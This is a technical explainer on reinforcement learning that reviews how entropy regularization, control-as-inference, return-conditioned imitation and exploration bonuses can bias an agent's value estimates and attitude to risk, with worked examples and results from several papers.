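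Since the softmax policy depends only on soft values, the designer can make the agent follow any policy in the chosen state without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A small compensating reward keeps the ordinary optimum unchanged. Zhang, Chang and Gao call this construction an entropy bifurcation extension. Applied to every state, it produces a problem whose best entropy-regularized policy is as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, while the best ordinary policy is as good as before. More training would not help, because the theorem describes the policy a perfect entropy-regularized learner would reach. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems and does not show how often such problems arise naturally.

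SAC and PPO were compared on more realistic control tasks, with five training runs per method. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curve, flying a quadrotor along a line and walking with a simulated four-legged robot. SAC could fly the quadrotor when it controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors. SAC did better than PPO at hopping, balancing a jointed arm and getting round a wall, where the entropy reward helped the agent leave a mediocre solution.

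In one critical state, the vehicle was about to leave its path. SAC's soft values were highest for driving on, further from the path. The critic without entropy gave its highest values to a small region of actions that braked and steered back, as PPO had learned to do.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so a better test changes only the use of entropy. Zhang, Chang and Gao modified SAC to compare the two critics' values over a sample of actions in each state. When the critics disagreed strongly, the policy update used the one without entropy. The table gives average total reward, where higher is better. It omits PPO because the paper shows PPO's results only in plots.

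| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, α adjusted automatically | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC, switching between critics | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

The modified agent did best on both tasks where SAC had struggled. The quadrotor result is more convincing, because the standard deviation across runs also fell, from 245 to 45. On the vehicle task, the standard deviations were between 637 and 868, so the improvement could be partly luck. The paper gives no such results for the four-legged robot. It doesn't recommend the method for general use, because comparing the two critics across the whole range of actions becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions.

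Zhan and colleagues also train one critic for reward and another for future entropy, but they always add the two when they update the policy. The reward critic gives a forecast that entropy doesn't inflate and that stays the same when α changes. This would not help the agent in the toy example, because the policy still maximizes the same sum.

### The same preference can keep an agent away from a cliff

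An agent that prefers states with many acceptable actions may also avoid danger, because there are often fewer safe actions near a hazard. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that the entropy of a policy restricted to safe actions is at most the logarithm of the number of those actions. They call an action viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it.

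The first test is a fenced cliff, a small grid related to the cliff walk in which SARSA and Q-learning chose different routes. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the target is the right-hand column, and each move outside the target loses 1 point. A fence keeps the agent from stepping into the cliff. Squares beside the cliff therefore offer three actions instead of four, so the entropy there is at most 1.10 instead of 1.39. At α = 4, this difference is worth up to 1.15 points, slightly more than the point lost by one extra move.

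The agent keeps its distance from the cliff, and its most likely route moves further away as α rises. Falling is impossible, so this caution can't come from an estimate of harm. When α is very high, the caution becomes counterproductive. An agent that starts on the left and maximizes entropy alone heads for the top left corner and never reaches the target.

Real hazards have no fence, so Massiani and colleagues replaced the fence with a penalty p for entering the cliff. A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty can make it perfectly safe. The researchers prove that for any temperature and any small probability δ, there is a penalty above which the best policy takes each non-viable action with probability at most δ in every state where failure is still avoidable. A large enough penalty also brings the policy's choices among viable actions as close as desired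 to those of the fenced agent. Above some finite penalty, the policy's most likely action is safe in every state where failure is still avoidable.

The distinction matters because a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per step becomes a 63 per cent chance over 1,000 steps. The agent would avoid these failures if it always took its most likely action, but during training it samples its actions at random.

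The necessary penalty also depends on the temperature, α. If a safe action's soft value is 10 points higher than an unsafe one's, then at α = 1 the agent takes the unsafe action about once for every 22,000 times it takes the safe one. At α = 5, it does so about once for every 7. A high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty, as Massiani and colleagues saw in the unfenced grid. So α makes an agent more cautious when failure is impossible or the penalty is large enough, and more reckless when the penalty is too small.

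They then trained SAC to balance a pendulum and to hop, using ten fixed temperatures with 25 training runs for each. The pendulum agent earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which it could not recover, and failed if it passed 90. Training involved no disturbances. In the tests, the agent chose its most likely action, and the researchers added random noise to that action. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure.

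| Temperature | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

For comparison, the pendulum's own actions range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1. Higher temperatures made both agents far more resistant to noise, though the highest was not the best, but the agents also earned less reward. The pendulum stood more upright, and some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures learned to stand still. Results for the hopper also varied widely between training runs. Massiani and colleagues prove that the best safe policy never collects less entropy as α rises, but the evidence that more entropy leads to fewer failures under noise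 comes from these experiments.

Results are more mixed when the agent's observations are noisy. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to control two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, with ten runs at each of five entropy settings. In the Lorenz system, agents that had received more entropy reward generally lost less performance under noise. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the benefit reversed at the highest setting. The entropy reward had fallen to zero after the first quarter of training in every run, so all the agents had the same final objective, and any lasting benefit must have come from the effect of entropy on earlier learning.

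### What decides whether entropy protects or endangers

In both the toy example and the fenced cliff, the agent avoids states where few actions are acceptable. These states are next to the danger in the fenced cliff, but they are the only way to succeed in the toy example. Whether the agent still collects entropy after it fails and how large the failure penalty is relative to α can also affect the outcome. Changing one feature of the toy example at a time shows how much each condition matters.

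| Version of the toy example | Soft value, good state | Soft value, bad state | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, α = 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | Bad |
| No entropy in the bad state | −0.61 | −1.00 | Good |
| Bad state loses 2 points instead of 1 | −0.61 | −1.31 | Good |
| α = 0.2 | +0.68 | −0.86 | Good |
| Successful actions span 1.0 instead of 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.31 | Good |

Any one of the four changes corrects the preference. In the original version, the agent prefers the good state only if the 2-point difference in reward exceeds the temperature α times the logarithm of the ratio between the two widths, which comes to 2.3α. The temperature must therefore be below 0.87. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would raise this threshold to 8.7, so whether a temperature is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards.

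In the unfenced grid, the agent keeps collecting the entropy bonus after it falls. It stays in the cliff for good, can choose any of the four actions there, and no longer loses a point per step. With γ = 0.95, the bonus is worth 27.7α, the same as at the target, so only the penalty makes falling worse than succeeding. If a fall ended the episode, the agent would lose those 27.7α points, a loss that grows with the temperature α. Massiani and colleagues ended episodes at failure in their pendulum and hopper tests, and note that this acts as an additional penalty.

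The additional penalty exists only if the agent's future entropy is positive. With precise continuous control, future entropy may be negative, and ending the episode then avoids the negative entropy terms. In the toy example at α = 2, the good state has a soft value of −2.2, so the agent prefers to lose 1 point and stop.

A low temperature also gives less protection in long tasks than the table suggests. If the agent must choose its actions from an interval a tenth as wide on a safe route as on a doomed one, the entropy bonus favors the doomed route by only 0.46 points a step at α = 0.2. For a robot that must control four motors this precisely, the difference is 1.8 points a step, which can add up to more than a large penalty over a long episode. Zhan and colleagues set a much lower entropy target for two simulated walking robots than for their other tasks, because those robots were especially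 likely to fall when they acted too randomly.

### Soft updates can reduce maximization bias

Entropy regularization can also make value estimates *more* accurate, because a softer rule than taking the highest estimate gives less weight to chance overestimates. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) based G-learning on this idea in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*.

G-learning penalizes the agent for departing from a simple prior policy ρ, such as choosing every action equally often. (Developers of language models use a similar penalty to keep a model close to a reference version.) Fox and colleagues work with costs, but in terms of reward the value of the next state becomes

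$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \rho(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

With equal prior probabilities, G-learning's value for a state is the ordinary soft value minus α log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Subtracting that constant removes the reward for pure randomness, so the result lies between the average of the action-value estimates and the highest one. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the highest estimate, and G-learning becomes Q-learning. As α grows, it approaches the average, which is the value of choosing uniformly at random.

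Suppose one route is worth 10 and another 9, and the estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The state is worth 10 to an agent that knows which route is better.

| Rule for valuing the state | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 10.25 | +0.25 |
| Soft value, α = 0.4 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Soft value, α = 1 | 9.80 | −0.20 |
| Average of the estimates | 9.50 | −0.50 |

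The average is too low because it is calculated as if the agent took the worse route half the time. At α = 0.4, this error and maximization bias cancel almost exactly. Fox and colleagues prove that for any single update, some temperature makes the two errors cancel, provided that the current estimates are unbiased. But finding that temperature would require knowing the true values, and it differs from state to state. If both routes were worth 10, for example, the soft value at α = 0.4 would be 0.36 too high.

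In the paper's experiments, the temperature starts high and falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates so far. Early value estimates are noisy and need strong softening, but once they are more accurate, assuming that the agent acts at random introduces more error than the noise does. The speed of the decline is chosen by trial, using five short preliminary runs.

Tests of G-learning used an 8-by-8 grid, where the agent sometimes slid to a neighbouring square, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the two versions with random costs, G-learning's estimates were less biased and had a lower average error than those of Q-learning, double Q-learning and three other methods, and it produced better policies. Even a method that valued every state as if the agent would always act at random did better than Q-learning at first, although it later settled on the wrong values.

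G-learning also kept away from the edge in a cliff walk, even more reliably than a variant of SARSA, although its updates, like those of Q-learning, ignore the agent's exploratory moves. Next to the cliff, a good policy has to rule out stepping down. This is a large departure from choosing all actions equally often, so it incurs a large penalty. Away from the cliff, random moves do little harm and the penalty is small. The caution is temporary, because the penalty counts for less as the temperature falls, and the learned values approach those of Q-learning, which favour the route along the edge.

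## Control as inference: how an exponential average hides bad luck

Entropy-regularized learning can also be derived by treating the choice of an action as an inference problem. The problem is to infer which actions probably led to a good outcome, given that everything turned out well. When outcomes depend partly on chance, solving this problem directly overrates gambles, because assuming that a gamble turned out well also means assuming good luck. The resulting value estimate leaves out most of the harm that bad luck would have done.

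### From the probability of success to a value

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, labels every step as either optimal or not. A step with reward r is optimal with probability exp(r). Since a probability can't exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative, which a designer can arrange by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and calculates the probability of each action given that assumption.

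Let β(s,a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal if the agent takes action a in state s. The current step must succeed, and so must everything after it:

$$\beta(s,a) = e^{r(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\beta(s')\big]$$

Now write Q(s,a) for the logarithm of β(s,a) and V(s′) for the logarithm of β(s′). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

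Levine leaves out discounting here. V is a soft value, which combines the actions available in a state as before. An ordinary Bellman equation uses the plain average of V over the possible next states, E[V(s′)], whereas this one uses an exponential average, in which the best outcomes count far more than the rest.

Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal chance to a state worth +1 or a state worth −100. Its expected value is −49.5, but the exponential average is

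$$\log\big(\tfrac12 e^{1} + \tfrac12 e^{-100}\big) \approx 1 - 0.69 = 0.31$$

The agent would rate this gamble above a sure value of 0. Changing the −100 to −1,000,000 would still leave the estimate at 0.31. In general, if a good outcome worth v has probability 1 − p, the exponential average is at least v + log(1 − p). A 1 per cent chance of disaster therefore lowers the estimate by about 0.01 at most, however bad the disaster is.

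With a temperature α, the exponential average becomes α log E[exp(V/α)]. The gamble is then worth −37 at α = 100 and +0.93 at α = 0.1. Although a lower temperature brings an agent like SAC closer to maximizing reward, it moves this average toward the value of the best possible outcome.

This error comes from a changed objective. The figure of 0.31 is the correct logarithm of a success probability (up to the constant subtracted from the rewards), and more data would only confirm it. If we subtract 1 from each reward so that none is positive, the gamble succeeds with probability 0.50 and the sure option with probability exp(−1), or 0.37. The gamble is more likely to succeed in this sense, and changing its loss from −10 to −100 would barely affect that probability because both count as near-certain failures.

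### Conditioning on success changes the assumed world

Assuming success also alters the probabilities of events that the agent doesn't control. By Bayes' rule, the next state now has the probability

$$p(s'|s,a,\text{success}) = p(s'|s,a)\,\frac{\exp V(s')}{\mathbb{E}[\exp V(s')]}$$

In the example, the probability of the catastrophe falls from one half to about 10⁻⁴⁴.

Levine compares this to an agent that can influence the world's dynamics but pays a penalty for departing from the true ones. The exponential average is what such an agent could achieve:

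$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[\exp V] = \max_q\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[V] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

Here p is the true distribution of next states, q is the one the agent would like, and the KL divergence is the penalty. Turning a fair coin into a certain win has a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, which leaves 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. Removing a rare disaster has an even smaller penalty because it changes the distribution only slightly. Real agents cannot change these probabilities, and Levine warns that the resulting policies can lead to disastrous outcomes.

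### The variational repair

Variational inference approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family. Levine chooses a family in which the starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities, so that only the policy can vary. The aim is to minimize the KL divergence from the success-conditioned distribution over whole episodes. Because the true transition probabilities now appear on both sides of the comparison, they cancel, and what remains is to maximize

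$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

This is the entropy-regularized objective at a temperature of 1. Its solution satisfies the ordinary soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

The gamble is now worth −49.5. When the alternative is a certain 0, the agent that conditions on success gambles 58 per cent of the time, while the repaired agent gambles about three times in 10²².

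Standard maximum-entropy methods such as SAC use the repaired equation, so they avoid this fault. They apply the exponential average only to the agent's own actions, which it controls, and take an ordinary average over chance outcomes. If every action has a single possible outcome, the two equations are identical, so a test in a deterministic environment would not reveal which one a program uses.

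The fault does affect methods that use the exact success-conditioned policy when outcomes depend on chance, or that maximize the probability of success directly. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, mention one published algorithm, based on expectation-maximization, whose policy is risk-seeking for this reason. Planners that search a learned model for the best combination of actions and outcomes may also have this fault, because they can select chance outcomes as if they controlled them.

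The repair weakens the case for treating control as inference. It maximizes a lower bound on the log probability of success, and in the gamble that bound is almost 50 points below the true log probability. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) argue in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that if an algorithm behaves well only when researchers make it maximize a lower bound, the probability of success is probably not what they wanted to maximize.

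### Reversing the sign of the exponent

The same exponential average can make an agent cautious. Ito and Kashima replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a special case. The transitions stay fixed, as in Levine's repair, but a parameter η now sets the agent's attitude to risk. In terms of reward, the next state contributes

$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-\eta V(s'))\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]$$

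The approximation holds for small η. A positive η penalizes variance and a negative η rewards it. As η approaches 0, the method becomes ordinary maximum-entropy control, and as η approaches −1, its policy becomes the one conditioned on success.

| η | Value of the gamble on +1 or −100 | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.3 | Seeking |
| −0.1 | −5.9 | Seeking |
| −0.01 | −37.3 | Seeking |
| 0 (limit) | −49.5 | Neutral |
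| 0.01 | −61.7 | Averse |
| 0.1 | −93.1 | Averse |
| 1 | −99.3 | Averse |

A large positive η makes the agent extremely overcautious. At η = 1, it assigns a value of −86 to a gamble that yields −100 one time in a million and +1 otherwise.

Ito and Kashima built a risk-sensitive version of SAC and trained it to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. They then lengthened the pendulum by 25 or 50 per cent without retraining. Policies trained with a higher η lost less performance, and at η = 0.02 the distribution of costs barely changed. Ordinary SAC with the longest pendulum produced a second cluster of episodes with very high costs. Training failed when η was above 0.03 or below −0.03, because the exponentials became numerically unstable.

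This is weak evidence that the objective itself caused the robustness. The pendulum moves deterministically, and Ito and Kashima prove that in a deterministic world the best policy is the same for every η. The differences probably arose from how the networks learned, or from the choice of a single policy to test at each setting.

Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, apply exponential utility to a different kind of uncertainty, the disagreement between critics. The lower of two estimates, which TD3 and SAC use, equals their mean minus their standard deviation. For estimates of 14 and 11, this gives 12.5 − 1.5 = 11. An agent with a risk-averse exponential utility would also lower its estimate of an uncertain value, so Nauman and Cygan interpret these pessimistic critics as risk-averse and optimistic ones as risk-loving.

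The match is only approximate. If the estimates are normally distributed, exponential utility subtracts a multiple of the variance. With a multiple of 1, that would give 10.25 here. The two kinds of caution also protect against different things. If both critics correctly value the gamble at −49.5, they agree, so taking the minimum adds no caution about the −100.

### Imitating only the best episodes

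Some agents learn by imitation, without a critic. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict which action a recorded agent took, given the situation and the total reward that followed (the return). To get good behaviour, the user asks for the actions that go with a high return. But high returns come from luck as well as skill, so copying those actions may not produce a high return again.

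Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated car that followed another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the lead car braked hard at the last possible moment, and the other half it sped away. The agent earned points for distance and lost 100 for a crash. Its training data, about 100,000 steps, came from controllers that ranged from cautious to too aggressive. The table gives averages over three training runs with 100 trials each.

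| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the data | 58.0 | 100% |
| Separate models of driver and world | 78.5 | 100% |

When asked for the highest return, the agent crashed every time the lead car braked. The highest returns in the data came from episodes in which an aggressive driver happened to follow a car that sped away. Villaflor and colleagues' own method, the last in the table, predicts the agent's behaviour and the world's response separately. It then picks the behaviour with the best worst case. The risk-averse average approaches this worst case as η grows.

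The effect was less clear in a more realistic driving simulator. On one set of routes, asking for the highest return succeeded in 92 per cent of drives, compared with 95 per cent for plain imitation, but the result varied widely between training runs. On another set, it led to 1.7 collisions per kilometre, compared with 4.6 for plain imitation.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, even with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can reliably reach its target only if knowing that an episode reached the target reveals nothing more about how the world behaved. Success-conditioning violated this condition in Levine's equations. When the condition fails, more data doesn't help. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames than with a twentieth as many. To address this, Paster and colleagues group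 episodes by the agent's behaviour, ignoring luck as far as possible, and condition the agent on a high average return within a group.

These failures seem to conflict with a result in Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. If success is a yes-or-no event and the agent imitates its successful episodes exactly, its success rate never falls. The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers whatever the designer has defined as success. Suppose an agent starts by choosing equally often between the gamble on +1 or −100 and the sure 0:

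| Definition of success | Success rate, gamble | Success rate, sure option | Gambles after one round | Gambles after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of at least 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability exp(return − 1) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 58% | 96% |
| Probability proportional to return, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.1% |

Success becomes more likely under all three definitions, but the average return rises only under the third. Russo recommends this kind of labelling because the probability of success then equals the rescaled expected return. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds of exact conditioning converge to the best policy that uses only actions the agent tried at the start.

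Progress can be very slow, however. In Russo's example of two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one round raises the overall success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent. A return threshold can speed this up by separating good options from mediocre ones more sharply. Russo also simulated 100 options, one of which reliably earned about 0.9 while the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Moderately high thresholds selected for the reliable option and improved the average return much faster than proportional labelling. Thresholds set too high selected for the volatile options, which occasionally exceeded them by luck, and the average return fell.

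## Exploration bonuses: value added for novelty

Exploration bonuses counter the hot stove effect by making rarely tried states and actions look better than the evidence justifies. The designer adds this value deliberately, and it normally shrinks as the agent explores. It distorts judgments of risk when it stays in the critic after learning stops.

### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Researchers call the underlying principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. If an agent overestimates a route's value, it takes the route, sees what happens and lowers the estimate. If it underestimates the value, it avoids the route and collects no data that could raise the estimate. Early estimates are bound to be wrong, so a designer who wants the agent to find the best route is better off setting them too high.

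The simplest way to add value for novelty is to start every estimate far above anything the agent could earn. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, put the optimism in the agent's model of the world instead. For every action, the model starts with one imaginary visit to a "Garden of Eden" that pays a very high reward forever. Each time the agent actually takes the action, the imaginary visit counts for less. They tested the method in a 50-by-50 maze with the best goal in the far corner and poorer goals in two other corners. The optimistic agent learned a policy at least 95 per cent as good as the best one in all 20 runs, while an ε-greedy agent that acted at random a fifth of the time did so in none.

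Szita and Lőrincz also prove a limit on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best policy *from its current state*. This comparison ignores irreversible damage. If a robot drives down a stairwell and breaks, no policy can earn any reward from there, so all its later steps count as near-optimal. The agent can therefore stay within the limit even if it makes a fatal mistake.

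Optimism therefore works only if the agent can survive the visit that would correct its error. The agent must also still be learning, or the visit will correct nothing.

### How a small bonus becomes a large value

A common bonus depends on n, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state:

$$b(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The constant β sets the scale of the bonus, and the square root matches the rate at which the error of an average shrinks. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) mentions two algorithms from 2008 that use this bonus to guarantee optimistic estimates.

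With β = 1 and 100 visits, the bonus is 0.1. But if the designer adds it to the reward, bootstrapping also includes the discounted bonuses from all later steps in the value. If the visit count is also 100 at each of those steps and γ = 0.99, the value rises by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

| Visits to each step | Bonus per step | Added to the value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
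| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Cutting the added value to a tenth takes a hundred times as many visits. The bonus also raises the value of familiar places that lead to unfamiliar ones. Suppose a robot has travelled a 50-step corridor 10,000 times, and the corridor leads to a wing where it has visited each step 100 times. The bonuses add 6.4 points to the value at the start of the corridor, and 6.1 of those points come from the wing.

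Adding a bonus to the reward changes the agent's objective. The designer can avoid this by adding the bonus only when the agent chooses an action. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + b(s,a), while the critic still learns from the task reward alone. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) call this a value bonus in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that an agent has to try an action before it receives a reward bonus for it. A value bonus can be high for an action the agent has never tried.

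Optimistic initial values also encourage first visits without a bonus, but the optimism can take a long time to wear off. If an action is worth 10, its estimate starts at 100, and each trial closes a tenth of the gap, the estimate is still 20.9 after 20 trials. In a table of values, the estimate for an action that the agent never tries stays at 100.

### Novelty measured by prediction error

Counting visits fails when the agent observes camera images, because it may never receive exactly the same image twice. Pseudo-counts address this by treating similar states as repeat visits. Another method is to train a network to predict the next observation and use its error as the bonus. The error tends to be large in unfamiliar places and to shrink as the agent gathers data there.

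A bonus based on prediction error doesn't shrink to zero if the observations are random. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin that shows 0 or 1, and the bonus is the squared error of its prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, so the bonus is 0.25 on every toss. At γ = 0.99, these bonuses add 25 points to the value of watching the coin, however long the agent has already watched it. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching static on a screen.

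*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the network has to predict. Its method, RND, passes each observation through a network with fixed random weights, which outputs a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and its error is the bonus. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is no randomness in what the second network has to predict.

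"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) compared the two kinds of bonus on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. The agent with RND scored 8,152 on average, an agent without a bonus scored 2,497, and an agent with a bonus for failing to predict the next observation scored 400. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous move at random, so the last agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next when it was near a doorway, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

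RND is still vulnerable to static, because every new pattern of static is an unfamiliar observation. Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using a simulated car in a valley. They gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the state space each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

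| Basis of the bonus | Without the noise action | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, limited to features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress, Hou and colleagues' own method, rewards the fall in prediction error from one model update to the next. The coin yields no bonus, because the error is 0.25 both before and after an update. The agent using this method lost the least coverage, but its results under noise varied so much between runs that its lead over the ensemble is uncertain.

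Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gain, meaning the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, fall to zero once the agent is certain enough. Prediction-error bonuses are not guaranteed to do so when outcomes are random.

A bonus can also stay high in dangerous situations. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and walking between laser gates. They suggest that such situations stay novel for longer than safe ones because they are hard to get into and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

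Burda and colleagues also reduced this agent's loss from dying by letting future novelty bonuses continue past "game over", which led it to explore more rooms. If death had ended the bonuses, an agent expecting a bonus of 0.1 per step would have lost up to 10 points by dying. They argue that a player who loses a game can start again, but that may not be true of a robot that falls off a roof.

### The bias before the bonus fades

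A bonus that eventually disappears can still do harm before then. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem as bias with finite samples. In theory, the bonus must fade more slowly than 1/n to guarantee that the agent converges to the best policy. A bonus that fades this slowly can still distort the policy after as much training as is practical.

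Stored experience worsens the distortion because most programs calculate the bonus when the agent collects a step and never update it. After 100 visits to the same state and action, the current bonus is 0.1, but the stored bonuses average 0.186. A critic trained evenly on them would overestimate the task value by up to 18.6 points instead of 10.

Whitney and colleagues trained agents in a 40-by-40 grid, giving each one 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. An agent without an exploration bonus soon learned the best route, while one with a bonus in its reward kept wandering. They then tested SAC on four simulated control tasks, with eight runs each. Adding a bonus to the reward made SAC perform much worse on two tasks and no better on the others. On harder versions with sparse rewards, the bonus helped on two tasks and hurt on two.

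Their own method, DEEP, trains one policy on the task reward and another on up-to-date bonuses. During training the agent favours actions that both policies make likely, and in tests it uses the task policy alone. DEEP did at least as well as plain SAC on all eight versions and learned much faster on the hard ones. They also trained a single policy on the sum of separate critics, but this never beat the ordinary bonus. Separate critics keep the task estimate free of bonuses, but a policy that maximizes their sum still favours novelty.

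### Visits that teach the agent nothing

Optimism works because visits correct errors, so a bonus is useful only if it leads the agent to informative visits. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that several standard bonuses can fail to do this even when the agent maximizes them perfectly.

Their example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the agent is told whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a colourful display turns off. In play mode, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, so the agent can't learn anything from it. The agent can hear the alarm in both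 modes.

If the agent skips inspection, no period of silence can settle the question, because the alarm might still ring later. But every policy that maximizes the count-based bonus over 64 steps or more skips inspection. The display keeps producing labels that earn a larger bonus than the nearly constant signal after inspection. A bonus for surprising observations leads to the same choice at every discount factor. So does a bonus for empowerment, the agent's influence over what it will observe, because the agent's buttons change the display.

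Information gain does better because it favours inspection over any finite number of steps and at every discount factor below 1. But with no discounting and unlimited time, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits, because an agent that listens forever will eventually hear any alarm that rings. Viteri and colleagues prove that policies tied in this way have no real difference in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

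The example is artificial and the results concern perfect maximization, so they don't show how often trained agents fail this way. They do show that a large novelty bonus doesn't prove an agent has investigated a hazard. If the alarm signalled a fault in the machine, an agent could collect bonuses for years without checking for the fault.

### Keeping the task estimate separate

The most direct way to keep bonuses out of a task estimate is to learn two values. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, train Q on the task reward and U on the exploration bonus, and the agent chooses by

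$$Q(s,a) + \kappa\,U(s,a)$$

When separate critics learn the task value and the exploration value, setting the exploration weight κ to zero turns exploration off immediately, without retraining. With a single critic, changing the weight affects only future rewards, so past bonuses remain in the value estimate. Szita and Lőrincz had already proposed separating the two values, and noted that the task value may converge even if the exploration value never does.

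The separation keeps all bonuses out of the task critic's targets, but Q may not describe the policy the agent will use after training. For instance, Szita and Lőrincz update the task value using the action that looks best when exploration value is included, so their Q estimates the task reward of the exploring policy. Maximization bias and unrepresentative data can also distort Q.

Wahab and colleagues' algorithm, VBE (value bonuses with ensemble errors), updates its task critic using the action that looks best without the bonus. To get the bonus, it measures how well other networks have learned values that the program already knows. The program creates a random function f and gives each step the artificial reward

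$$r_f = f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')$$

With these rewards, the true value of every action is exactly f(s,a). If f is 3 in the corridor and 2 at the doorway, and γ is 0.9, the corridor's artificial reward is 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, and its value is 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. A second network learns these values by bootstrapping, and its error shows how far learning has progressed. The program repeats this with several random functions and uses the largest error as the bonus. Bootstrapping tends to keep the corridor's error high until the network has also learned the doorway's value.

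Wahab and colleagues tested exploration on a grid called Deepsea, with no rewards. On a version with 1,275 reachable states, VBE visited all of them within 10,000 episodes, while RND and another method with reward bonuses soon stopped finding many new states. VBE also learned fastest and had the best final performance on four small control tasks. Its advantage was much smaller on six Atari games, with three runs each. VBE and RND did about equally well in several of the games, and RND did slightly better in *Pitfall*.

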